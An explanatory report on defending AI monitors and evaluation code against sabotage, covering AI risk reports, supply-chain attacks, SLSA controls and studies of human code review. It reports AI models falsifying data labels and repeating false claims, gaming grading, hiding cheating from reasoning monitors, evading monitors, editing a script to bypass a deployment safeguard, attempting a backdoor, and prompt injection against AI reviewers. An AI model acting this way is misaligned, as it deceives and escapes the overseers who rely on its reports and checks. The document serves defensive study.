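Models can also sabotage when told to. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Monitors could usually catch highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Subtler sabotage, which would probably include quietly weakening a safety check, is hard to tell from an honest mistake without some view of the model's reasoning. These experiments test whether a model can carry out sabotage and reveal little about whether it is inclined to. The ability is still a concern because an attacker could give the instruction. The intruder who broke into LiteLLM in October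 2026 started from a system in which AI agents wrote pull requests, and whoever controls such a system may be able to direct its agents as well as steal from it.

Evidence on unprompted sabotage comes from simulations and is mixed. AISI had Astra assist with safety research in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage and very few refusals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Gaming a grade is a different fault from sabotage, but it would matter if the same model maintained the grading code.

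Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe other simulations that produced sabotage. Frontier models acting as autonomous agents in high-stakes scenarios covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Such case studies show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. In a further 20,000 runs, the instructions explained that inaccurate labels would harm the welfare of AI systems, and Astra falsified none. Careless errors would not have disappeared with that explanation, so the result suggests that Astra had falsified labels because it thought this would protect AI welfare, a goal nobody had given it. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes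 repeated the false claims to a person or held back a correction. The task involved data, not code, but an evaluation harness depends on correct labels as much as on correct code.

There is some evidence that models sabotage research for ends that nobody gave them, at rates that vary enormously between models. None of these organisations has reported a model doing this to safety tooling in real work. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence in either direction, because testing lasted three days and Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Google's clean result on safety monitoring calls for similar caution, since it also comes from tests that a capable model might recognise.

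### Code that AI laboratories' own models write

An AI agent working inside an AI company doesn't need fake accounts to submit malicious changes, because proposing changes is its job. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases. Some of the AI-written code at such companies will inevitably go into the evaluations and monitors they use to judge their models.

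Anthropic has treated malicious changes by AI models as a risk all year. Its February *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several pathways to catastrophe, three of them closely tied to code. A model might deliberately sabotage a particular piece of safety research. It might underperform slightly across much safety work, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging. Or it might plant backdoors to help future misaligned models, whose aims would conflict with their developers' intentions. At the time, Anthropic cited as partial reassurance its models' limited ability to carry out long software tasks or to reason without writing the reasoning down.

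Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered newer models, including Mythos 5, and raised the company's rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". The argument now has eight parts. Anthropic starts by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It expects little harm from the misbehaviour it already knows about. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. Four kinds of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests.

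Misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances is harder to rule out, so Anthropic argues instead that its expected harm is low. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment or the known kind, but rates them as only "somewhat likely" to succeed if the misalignment were pervasive and undetected. Its remaining claims are that it has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

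This is a serious argument, and its main strength is that it relies on several layers of protection. To cause a catastrophe, a model would need harmful aims that testing missed, enough skill to hide its actions, and a way past the safeguards. Anthropic also states the argument's weaknesses. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, those capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and the models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

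Anthropic distinguishes after-the-fact monitoring, much of which is automated, from blocking interventions, which can stop something before it takes effect. It counts pull-request reviews as blocking, along with sandboxes and protection for the files that contain its models. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use inside the company, including training and evaluation runs, and the monitors can page someone who can stop the work. After-the-fact monitoring may still lead to the removal of a sabotaged change, but if the change has disabled part of an evaluation harness, the company may already have relied on the score. An outsider judging such a system should therefore ask what share of changes to safety tooling a person reads before the merge, and whether the AI reviewer is the same model that wrote the code.

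METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about these risks several times, including in March and October 2026. For the March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials. METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. METR also ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

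The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more critical. The reviewers' best guess is that Anthropic is right about the overall level of risk, but they disagree about why. They attribute the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the safeguards or the alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

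The disagreement over reasons matters more than the agreement on the rating, because limited capability protects a company only until it builds a more capable model, whereas good safeguards and alignment training might carry over to the next one. If METR is right, the August conclusion could soon be out of date.

METR's criticism also has limitations. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not test the monitors themselves. Their doubts about monitoring rest on examples that Anthropic chose to show them. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change during its check before publication.

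Other disclosures support METR's doubts. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists lapses that Anthropic admitted in August. In one, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. In another, Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts that a monitor would otherwise find.

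Google measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). When training penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have recorded an improvement, so a clean reasoning log does not justify skipping the diff when reviewing changes to safety tooling.

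## Controlling who can change the code and what gets released

Carefully reviewing a diff achieves little if its author can merge it without approval or publish a release built from different code. The table lists controls against both, in a sensible order for adopting them. The costs are rough estimates for a project with a few maintainers.

| Control | What it proves | Cost to a small project | Who defeats it |
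|---|---|---|---|
| List the files on which safety depends | Nothing alone, but it shows where the other controls must apply | An afternoon, then upkeep | Anyone who attacks through an unlisted file |
| Name required reviewers for those files | Someone who knows the code approved the change | Delays when that person is away | The named reviewer, or a thief using their account |
| Stop authors approving their own changes | At least two accounts took part | A second active maintainer | Someone who controls two authorised accounts |
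| Require a second approver | Two accounts besides the author's agreed | Often out of reach with fewer than three maintainers | A thief with several accounts, or an author who fools both reviewers |
| Protect branches and release tags | Nobody has replaced the history or moved a version label | Minutes | An administrator, or a thief with an administrator's token |
| Sign commits | The holder of a particular key made this exact commit | Key set-up for each contributor | A dishonest maintainer, or malware on a signer's computer |
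| Build releases from reviewed source | A known build service made the file from a known revision | Days | Anyone who gets bad code into that revision |
| Make builds reproducible | Independent builders get the same file from the same source | Possibly weeks, plus someone to do the rebuilding | Anyone who gets bad code into the source |

Two published frameworks cover most of these controls. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard for grading how well a project protects its code and releases. Its current version, 1.2, added requirements for source code to the existing ones for builds. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes good practice in general terms and leaves the choice of tools to the organisation.

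SLSA's *Source* defines four levels. Level 1 requires only a version control system such as Git. At Level 2, the hosting platform preserves the full history and issues a tamper-resistant record of who made each change, when, and under which controls. At Level 3, the platform also enforces the organisation's own rules on chosen branches and tags. Level 4 adds review by two people. A level applies only from the revision at which the project adopted it, so reaching Level 4 today provides no evidence about whether someone merged a backdoor last year.

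### Which files, and whose approval

For an AI monitor, the list should include the detection rules and the code that loads them, but also the tests, the build and deployment scripts, the AI reviewer's instructions and the list itself. GPT-6 Astra bypassed a deployment safeguard by editing a script of this kind.

Workflow files belong on the list too. They set which programs GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs when something happens in a repository, and those programs often have access to passwords and keys. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reports that more than 500 accounts had been adding malicious workflow files since 7 October. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the count had reached 4,837 stolen accounts and 61,764 repositories by mid-November.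 The malicious workflow ran in more than 1,800 of those repositories, or about 3% (Zorz, 2026, *Check your GitHub repos*).

The attackers opened pull requests, and a project's automation may run a changed workflow as soon as the pull request opens, before anyone has reviewed it. Projects should therefore withhold secrets from any run that nobody has approved.

No list will be complete. OpenSSH's developers had no reason to list XZ Utils, because Linux distributions connected the two programs. Whoever draws up the list needs to look beyond the files in the safety tooling's own repository and trace what the tooling loads when it runs, including third-party libraries.

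The next step is to name people who must approve any change to the listed files. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the code owner approve all changes by other people. Read literally, this leaves the owner's changes unchecked, so a project also needs a rule that nobody can approve their own work.

SLSA's Level 4 closes this gap by requiring two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the author and one reviewer or two separate reviewers. Approval covers only the final version, so an author who edits the change after approval has to request it again. Code approved for one branch generally needs another review before it moves to a different one.

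The standard defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. An AI reviewer's approval therefore doesn't count towards the required two, and neither does an AI agent's authorship, so a change that an agent submits needs two human reviewers. In a common arrangement, one developer gives an agent a task, reads the result and approves it. This probably falls short of the standard because only one person has agreed to the change, even though the system records an author and a separate approver.

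Under SLSA, an organisation can, as an exception, let a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates libraries, merge changes without two-party review, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code alone. A language-model agent fits this definition badly, because anyone who writes its task or a document it reads can change what it does without touching its code. Granting such agents the exception for safety tooling would be unwise.

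Requiring two approvers besides a human author goes further than SLSA and protects against one careless or dishonest reviewer. Fake supporters can't satisfy the rule. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 agent's attempt lasted 34 hours, but however long it kept trying, its second account could not have supplied a valid approval because the project had never authorised that account.

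Stolen credentials are a bigger problem. In October 2026, the LiteLLM attacker met a two-person requirement with two stolen tokens, which shows that the rule requires two accounts, not necessarily two people. SLSA mentions a ban on tokens that work for whoever holds them, but only as a possible future requirement. In the meantime, an organisation can require a physical security key for each approval of a change to a listed file.

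A lone maintainer can't meet any of these approval rules, and finding a second person is risky. Lasse Collin needed help with XZ, and Jia Tan offered it. Under a two-person rule, the two trusted people would have been Collin and Jia Tan. Small projects might be safer if established maintainers of different projects reviewed each other's changes, limited to the listed files to keep the work manageable.

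Projects should also review decisions to grant maintainer rights. In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for irregular grants of these rights and low participation in review. They tried the method on 66 high-priority Debian packages and concluded that the open-source supply chain faces a range of risks. Such an assessment measures how vulnerable a project is to attack, so a poor result isn't evidence that anyone has attacked it.

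### Moved tags and rewritten history

A branch is a name that moves forward as people add commits. A tag, such as v1.2.3, names one particular revision, and users expect it to keep pointing there. But Git allows people to move tags and to overwrite a branch's history with a force-push. SLSA requires the platform to prevent anyone from moving or deleting a tag, and to let a branch advance only to revisions that descend from its current one.

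In the 2025 attack on the component tj-actions/changed-files, the attacker added a malicious commit and then moved all the component's version tags to it, as Lamb and colleagues explain. Projects that requested the component by version number began running the attacker's code even though nothing in their own repositories had changed, so their reviewers had no diff to read.

Lamb and colleagues' warning about the limits of two-person review holds for the projects that used the component, even those with protected branches and tags, because those projects' rules covered only their own code. The warning is less convincing for the component's own repository, where a ban on moving tags would have stopped the malicious code from spreading this way, unless the stolen token could also turn off the ban.

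Users of a component can protect themselves by requesting it by commit ID. Git computes this ID from the commit's contents, so an attacker can't attach it to different code. The drawback is that someone has to update the ID for every new version, and ought to review what changed. Trivy's attackers moved existing version tags in March 2026. The problem recurred in September, when two compromised components came back online with their tags still pointing at malicious code, as Zanki (2026) reports in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud*. Anyone restoring a project after an attack needs to check every tag first.

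PolinRider, a campaign that researchers link to North Korea, tampers with repositories' commit history. Its malware steals a developer's GitHub token from their computer and force-pushes malicious commits to repositories the developer can write to, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories* (2026). One variant hides in a small utilities package or a test-configuration file, which is another reason to put test files on the protected list.

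ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) describes attackers who rewrite a developer's existing commits instead of adding new ones. The rewritten commits keep their original author, message and date, so a maintainer who scrolls through the history sees the same entries as before. The article cites the security company Apiiro, which counted at least 7,609 affected repositories across 2,330 accounts, most of which belong to individual developers. By Apiiro's count, 2,040 of the repositories were hit between 27 October and 6 November.

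Rewriting history leaves a trace because each commit's ID depends on its contents and on the commits before it. Altering an old commit changes its ID and the IDs of all later ones, so anyone with an earlier copy of the repository can spot the mismatch, much as comparing two copies exposed the Linux kernel intrusion in 2003. SLSA also requires the platform to record when each branch moved and who moved it, so the log would show that a commit dated March was pushed in November.

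A ban on force-pushes would block the rewritten history and takes minutes to set up. It is weaker in a personal repository because the owner is also the administrator, so malware with the owner's full access might be able to lift the ban. A list of commit IDs stored where the owner's account can't reach it would still reveal the rewritten history.

The LiteLLM attacker used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule. Under SLSA, if any revision enters the branch while a control is off, the date from which the project can claim that control resets. Users who check the records could then see that something had happened, but this would not have stopped the release. SLSA recommends requiring an administrator and at least one other trusted person to permanently delete history, and it makes sense to apply the same rule to weakening a review requirement.

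### Signed commits

Whoever makes a Git commit can enter any author and date. The tj-actions attacker used this to pose as a software-updating bot. A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence, because only someone with access to a particular private key can produce it, and it stops matching if anyone alters the commit.

When Datadog ran its AI reviewer on the tj-actions commit, the reviewer's explanation listed the missing signature, a misleading message and disguised code among the warning signs. Many honest developers don't sign their commits, so a missing signature is most informative in a project that requires one.

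Requiring signatures would make it harder for PolinRider to rewrite commits, since the altered commits would no longer match their old signatures. But the malware runs on the developer's computer, where it may be able to use the signing key to sign them again. Keeping the key on a separate device that the developer has to touch for each signature reduces this risk. Signing would not stop a maintainer like Jia Tan, who would have signed the backdoor.

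SLSA allows signatures as one way to identify contributors but doesn't require them, because the platform's login system can also identify them. A small project should therefore protect its branches and tags first. Where AI agents write code, each agent should have its own account and key. If agents sign with a developer's key, nobody can later tell which changes the developer made.

### From reviewed source to released file

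The XZ backdoor depended on a script that was in the release archive but not in the repository. A hosted build service can keep such files out of a release by fetching a specified revision from the repository, building it, and recording what it did. SLSA's Build track defines three levels of assurance for these records.

At Level 1 a record exists, which helps prevent honest mistakes such as building from the wrong commit, but it is trivial to forge. At Level 2 a hosted service generates and signs the record, so users can detect tampering after the build. At Level 3 the service also protects the build while it runs, by keeping separate builds from influencing one another and keeping its signing key out of reach of the build steps that the project writes. A malicious build step then can't forge the record without exploiting a flaw in the service.

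This would have helped with LiteLLM's March 2026 attack, because packages that the intruders uploaded directly could not have carried valid provenance from a Level 3 build of LiteLLM's source. However, SLSA leaves checking provenance to the software's users, so it would not have protected anyone whose installer didn't check.

Malware can also have valid provenance. On 28 August 2026, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* described a malicious release with valid provenance on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. Once installed, it stole cloud credentials and republished itself through npm and two other package indexes. Valid provenance is not evidence that anyone reviewed the source or that the person who started the build was authorized to do so. The same limitation applied to LiteLLM's October release, which the project's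 own pipeline built and signed.

The remedy is to require evidence about the source as well. Under SLSA's source requirements, the hosting platform issues a short summary of the level that each revision meets, which an installer or deployment system can check automatically. The standard defines a Level 4, but version 1.2 only permits labels up to Level 3 in these summaries, so anyone who needs proof of two-party review will need the underlying review records.

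A build is reproducible if different people starting from the same source and tools get files that are identical bit for bit. Most builds aren't reproducible without extra work, because their output depends on the current time, the order of files on a disk or slight differences between compiler versions. Removing these differences can take a small project weeks. The project then needs at least one independent party to rebuild each release and compare the results.

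With independent rebuilds, users no longer have to trust a single build service. An attacker who has taken over that service can sign a false record, but can't make an independent rebuild match it. Under SLSA, a later reproducible build can serve as a basis for Level 2 provenance. For a company's internal evaluation harness, another team with separate machines and credentials could do the rebuild.

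The rebuild has to start from the reviewed revision in the repository. Two people who rebuilt XZ from its release archive could have produced identical files, and both copies would have contained the backdoor.

### What NIST's revision changes

NIST published the draft of SSDF version 1.2 on 17 December 2025, in response to an executive order calling for updated guidance on secure software development, and planned to finalise it by 31 March 2026. NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1, from 2022, as final when it was updated on 13 April. A supplier who cites version 1.2 based on that draft is therefore citing proposed guidance.

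The draft adds two practices. The first is to improve security continuously throughout development, including through new scans for malicious content in files from suppliers. The second is to test updates thoroughly, release them in stages, keep a way to return to an earlier version, and deliver them through reliable systems.

Staged releases with waiting periods would help against attacks that people notice quickly. An organisation that waited a day before installing updates would have avoided LiteLLM's October release. Waiting helps much less when someone subtly weakens a monitor, because there may be no symptoms to report. Booth and colleagues also recommend preventing unauthorised returns to vulnerable versions. This matters for safety tooling because someone could disable a protection without writing any new code, by restoring a version from before it existed.

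Another new example recommends checking third-party libraries regularly for changes of ownership. Such a check would have drawn attention to event-stream when a stranger took it over. The draft also gives commit signing, code-owner approval and reproducible builds as examples, and its change log lists no revisions to them. NIST doesn't require organisations to follow any of the examples.

The draft defines code review as a person looking directly at code, and code analysis as using tools to find problems. Under these definitions, an AI reviewer performs code analysis. Organisations decide for themselves whether to use review, analysis or both, so one could follow the SSDF without any person reading changes to its safety tooling.

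### The AI reviewer's permissions

An AI reviewer runs with somebody's access rights and reads text written by strangers. The author of a pull request can put instructions to the model in that text, and no current model reliably ignores them. If the reviewer can only write comments, a successful attack produces a misleading review, but if the reviewer also holds a publishing key or can merge changes, the author may obtain the key or get the change merged.

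Attackers already target ordinary automation in a similar way. Researchers at the security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments across 61 public repositories, according to a Register report of 29 October 2026 summarised in Owen's *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (2026). Most were posted within 43 minutes on 1 September, 67 of them according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Ataques em massa miram repositórios no GitHub; 61 atingidos em 1 hora* (2026).

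Each post contained a hidden command, which would run only if a project's workflow treated text from outsiders as part of its instructions to the computer. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases and couldn't tell whether any code had changed. Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI reviewers were the target. But an AI reviewer reads the same kinds of posts, and an attacker who can persuade the model to act doesn't need a programming error in the workflow.

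Read access can also be dangerous. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an AI agent with access to all of an organisation's repositories leaked private data into public comments. Nobody has confirmed a real attack of this kind.

The safest arrangement splits the work between an AI reviewer and a separate, simple program. The reviewer can read only the pull request and the one repository it needs, with no access to secrets and no permission to change anything. It produces a verdict with comments, and the program checks that this output has the expected form before posting it. Merging still depends on the branch rules and the approval of the people they name. The reviewer's instructions should come from the protected branch, because otherwise a pull request could rewrite them. An author can still mislead the reviewer, but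 this arrangement limits the damage to a wrong verdict, which a human approver has a chance to correct.

GitHub's product for running AI agents in workflows now follows much of this design. Agents get read-only access by default, and separate jobs with narrower permissions make any changes, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). These defaults take little effort for a small project to adopt. They don't cover workflows that grant an agent direct write permission, or custom jobs that a project adds. Anyone assessing a set-up like this therefore has to read the permissions in each workflow file and check that changing them needs the same approval as changing the monitor.

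## How much human reviewers catch

Most of these controls end with a person approving a change, so their value depends on how often that person notices a flaw. Researchers have measured this by giving developers code with known flaws and counting how many find each one. When the developers weren't told to look for security problems, the share who found a given flaw ranged from 3% to 65%.

### Experiments with known flaws

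In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No reviewer found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't reliably more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they probably differed partly in how readily they flagged a problem.

Later experiments used changes about as short as an ordinary pull request. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 developers reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection flaw. It inserted a user's text directly into a database command, which let the user alter the command. For the other 66, the code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by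 entering a negative one.

Both flaws are missing checks on input, but reviewers found the SQL injection three times as often as the unchecked number. SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognisable pattern, while the unchecked number looks harmless until the reviewer imagines someone misusing it. Sabotage of safety tooling is likely to resemble the unchecked number, because a change such as stopping a monitor from loading one category of dangerous actions doesn't match any textbook attack.

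The researchers then told the developers who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and let them look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. In total, 60 of the 146 developers never found their flaw.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of instructions on 150 developers. The developers reviewed a 160-line change that wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. Some reviewers received no special instructions, and the others learned beforehand that the researchers were interested in security issues. The instruction raised the share who found at least one of the two flaws from 24% to 72%, a very large effect for a measure that takes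 so little effort. The paper describes this as making people eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied the order of files in code review. Their 106 participants reviewed five short files, with one ordinary bug in the first file and another in the last. About half the participants saw those two files swapped.

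| Experiment | Flaw | Told to look for security issues? | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues (2021) | SQL injection | No | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| | Unchecked number | No | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2022) | Passwords written to a log | No | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| | | Yes | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| | Outdated password protection | No | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| | | Yes | 25 of 41 (61%) |
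| Fregnan and colleagues | Missing boundary check, in first file | No | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| | Same flaw, in last file | No | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| | Missing "break" statement, in first file | No | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| | Same flaw, in last file | No | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The one person who noticed the logged passwords without a prompt worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this kind of mistake. Others in that group said they had focused on structure or readability. Three thought finding such a flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed someone else would do a separate security assessment.

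Reviewers' accounts of how much attention they pay to security are unreliable. In a survey by Braz and Bacchelli (2022), most respondents worked on security-sensitive software, but only nine mentioned security when asked what they focus on in review. After the survey mentioned security, 111 said they always considered it.

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and PHP. They found that reviewers had raised security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. But the comments don't show what share of flaws reviewers catch, because they leave out the flaws reviewers missed.

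### Reviewers facing deliberate sabotage

Unlike the reviewers in these experiments, students in a graduate computer security course two decades ago had reason to distrust whoever wrote the code. Pairs of students hid attacks in a small voting program, then searched programs that other pairs had sabotaged. Two teams audited each program. All but one of the attacks were found by at least one team, and about two-thirds were found by both, which works out to an average of roughly 80% for a single team.

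These students had large advantages. They knew that someone had tampered with the code, and they had worked on the original version themselves, though they couldn't compare the two versions by computer. The program was only about 2,000 lines of clean, well-commented code, and they had a week to audit two copies. Even so, some teams found the suspicious code without working out what it did. The exercise suggests that expecting sabotage, knowing the code and having time together help reviewers a lot, but it can't show how much each one contributed.

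A much newer experiment had the opposite result. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), over 100 developers worked with an AI coding agent that was sabotaging the project, and 94% didn't detect the sabotage. RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, a newsletter summary, adds that the 107 participants spent five hours building an online shop while the agent tried to send personal data to an outside address. The malicious code was committed in 83 of the 88 sessions without an automated monitor. Most participants (86%) reported a security-related background.

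Those developers were trying to finish an application, and nobody had asked them to check a completed change for sabotage. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a second, independent reviewer would catch. It is much more relevant to cases where the developer who gave an agent its task is the only person to approve the agent's work, and it is a strong argument against allowing that for safety tooling.

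There is little other evidence on how often human reviewers catch planted sabotage. The University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits", deliberately flawed patches sent to Linux kernel maintainers, were too few to give a rate. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes a 2026 test on nine machine-learning projects, but the human participants had help from language models, so the results don't show how much people catch on their own.

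A maintainer might do better or worse than the volunteers in the online experiments, who reviewed unfamiliar code in a single short session. The flaws in those experiments were common mistakes, and a saboteur can choose a less obvious one. A maintainer knows the code, which should help, but also has other work waiting and may trust the author. In the 2022 experiment, 357 of the 522 people who opened it didn't finish, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious. It would be unwise to assume that a lone reviewer catches even half of the sabotaged changes.

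### What raises or lowers the rate

An instruction to look for security problems has the best experimental support of any measure here, and checklists have much less. In the 2022 experiment, 35 people received a 22-question security checklist along with the instruction, and another 41 received a seven-question version tailored to the change. Neither group did significantly better than the people who had only the instruction. In all three groups, 46% found the logged passwords. Even among people with a checklist, lack of knowledge was a common reason for missing the outdated password protection, and a few people looked at the list only after finishing their review.

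*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) reports a similar result. Reviewers found 43% of defects without a checklist and 35% with one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Braz and colleagues cite another student experiment in which a checklist did help, so whether checklists help isn't settled. A checklist may still be worth keeping as a reminder, but a completed one is weak evidence that the review was good.

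An experiment also showed the effect of file order, but the effect was clear for only one of the two bugs, and the drop for the missing "break" statement could easily have been chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Even so, about three-quarters of them thought position had made no difference to whether they found the bug. Most review tools list files alphabetically, so whoever writes a change partly controls the order by choosing the file names.

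Records from real projects provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The difference is small, and the measure is crude. When more than half of all files count as buggy, many of those bugs probably had nothing to do with the change under review.

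In the same records, reviewers seem to give each file less attention when a change is large. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, adding ten files cuts the odds by about 60%. Later bug fixes were least common for pull requests of around ten files and more common for smaller and larger ones. Very small changes may not give a reviewer enough context. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so a large number of comments doesn't prove that a review was thorough.

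*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers performed worse on larger and more complex changes. Reviewers with more working memory were better at finding defects spread over several places in the code. MacIver (2016), a blogger summarising a book, says that review weakens at about 200 lines, probably counting only added lines, and becomes much less effective as the time spent approaches an hour. Those numbers are second-hand and best treated as rules of thumb.

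The evidence on review time is only correlational, and evidence on familiarity with the code is missing. People who spent longer on the 2022 review found the logged passwords more often, and those with longer interruptions found them less often. But the researchers didn't assign the times, and careful people may take longer. Developers who reviewed code frequently did better in the 2021 experiment, but this is also only a correlation. Both experiments used newly written code to avoid giving any participant an advantage, so they can't show how much knowing the code helps.

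### Workload in 2026

Agents now write the first draft of a large share of pull requests, but people still have to judge them. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports this warning from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They accept that AI-written contributions may get better, but say people would still have to assess the volume of them. Figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because each project governs itself.

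Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) likewise say in *Trust but Verify?* that people can't review pull requests as fast as agents produce them. They used a language model to look for risky patterns in 4,022 agent-written pull requests, and they suggest from the results that developers may have become less vigilant. They inferred this from the code and didn't watch anyone review it.

Each line of AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (spinellis.gr) argues that language models produce code that looks right even when it is faulty, and that people tend to check automated systems less than they should. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is backed by a measured drop in detection. None of these sources shows how much a reviewer's recall falls as the weekly load rises.

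Reviewers could keep the load manageable by reading closely only the files that safety depends on. If 1% of Datadog's weekly pull requests, or about 100, touched such files, two or three people could give each an hour of undivided attention.

### A procedure for reviewing a change to safety tooling

The first two steps below follow from the experiments. The others are judgements based on the participants' mistakes and on the attacks described earlier.

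1. Before opening the diff, write down what the software is supposed to prevent or detect, and ask how this change could weaken it. This gives the reviewer the security instruction that made so much difference in 2022.

2. Choose the reading order instead of accepting the tool's. Start with the files on the protected list and read the deleted lines before the added ones. Then read the tests, and finish with whatever is left. If the change has many files, take a break before the last few.

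3. Open the unchanged code that the change relies on. This includes the old version of anything rewritten or moved, every place that calls an altered function, and the settings and data that the program loads. For the monitor with the new loading function, compare the old and new lists of dangerous actions entry by entry. One participant in 2022 missed the outdated password protection after assuming that another part of the software could configure it. Find that other part and read it.

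4. For each check that the change removes, find where the program now does the same job. For each new path through the code, ask which check ought to be there. Try empty, negative and boundary values, and find out what happens when a check itself produces an error. If the program then carries on as though the check had passed, the protection is gone, much as XZ's sandbox was after the Landlock change.

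5. Ask which test would fail if someone deleted the check. If none would, request one before approving. Look closely at any test that the pull request edits or removes.

6. Keep reading after finding a problem. In the 2021 experiment, eight mentions among participants' reasons for missing the unchecked number were that they had taken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

7. Ask the author questions whose answers are possible to verify. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) describes a review of a voting program in which the researchers planted a bug and told reviewers to treat them as adversaries. To save time, they promised truthful answers only to factual questions that the reviewers could conceivably check for themselves. "Which function calls this one?" is a good question under that rule, and "Is this safe?" is a useless one.

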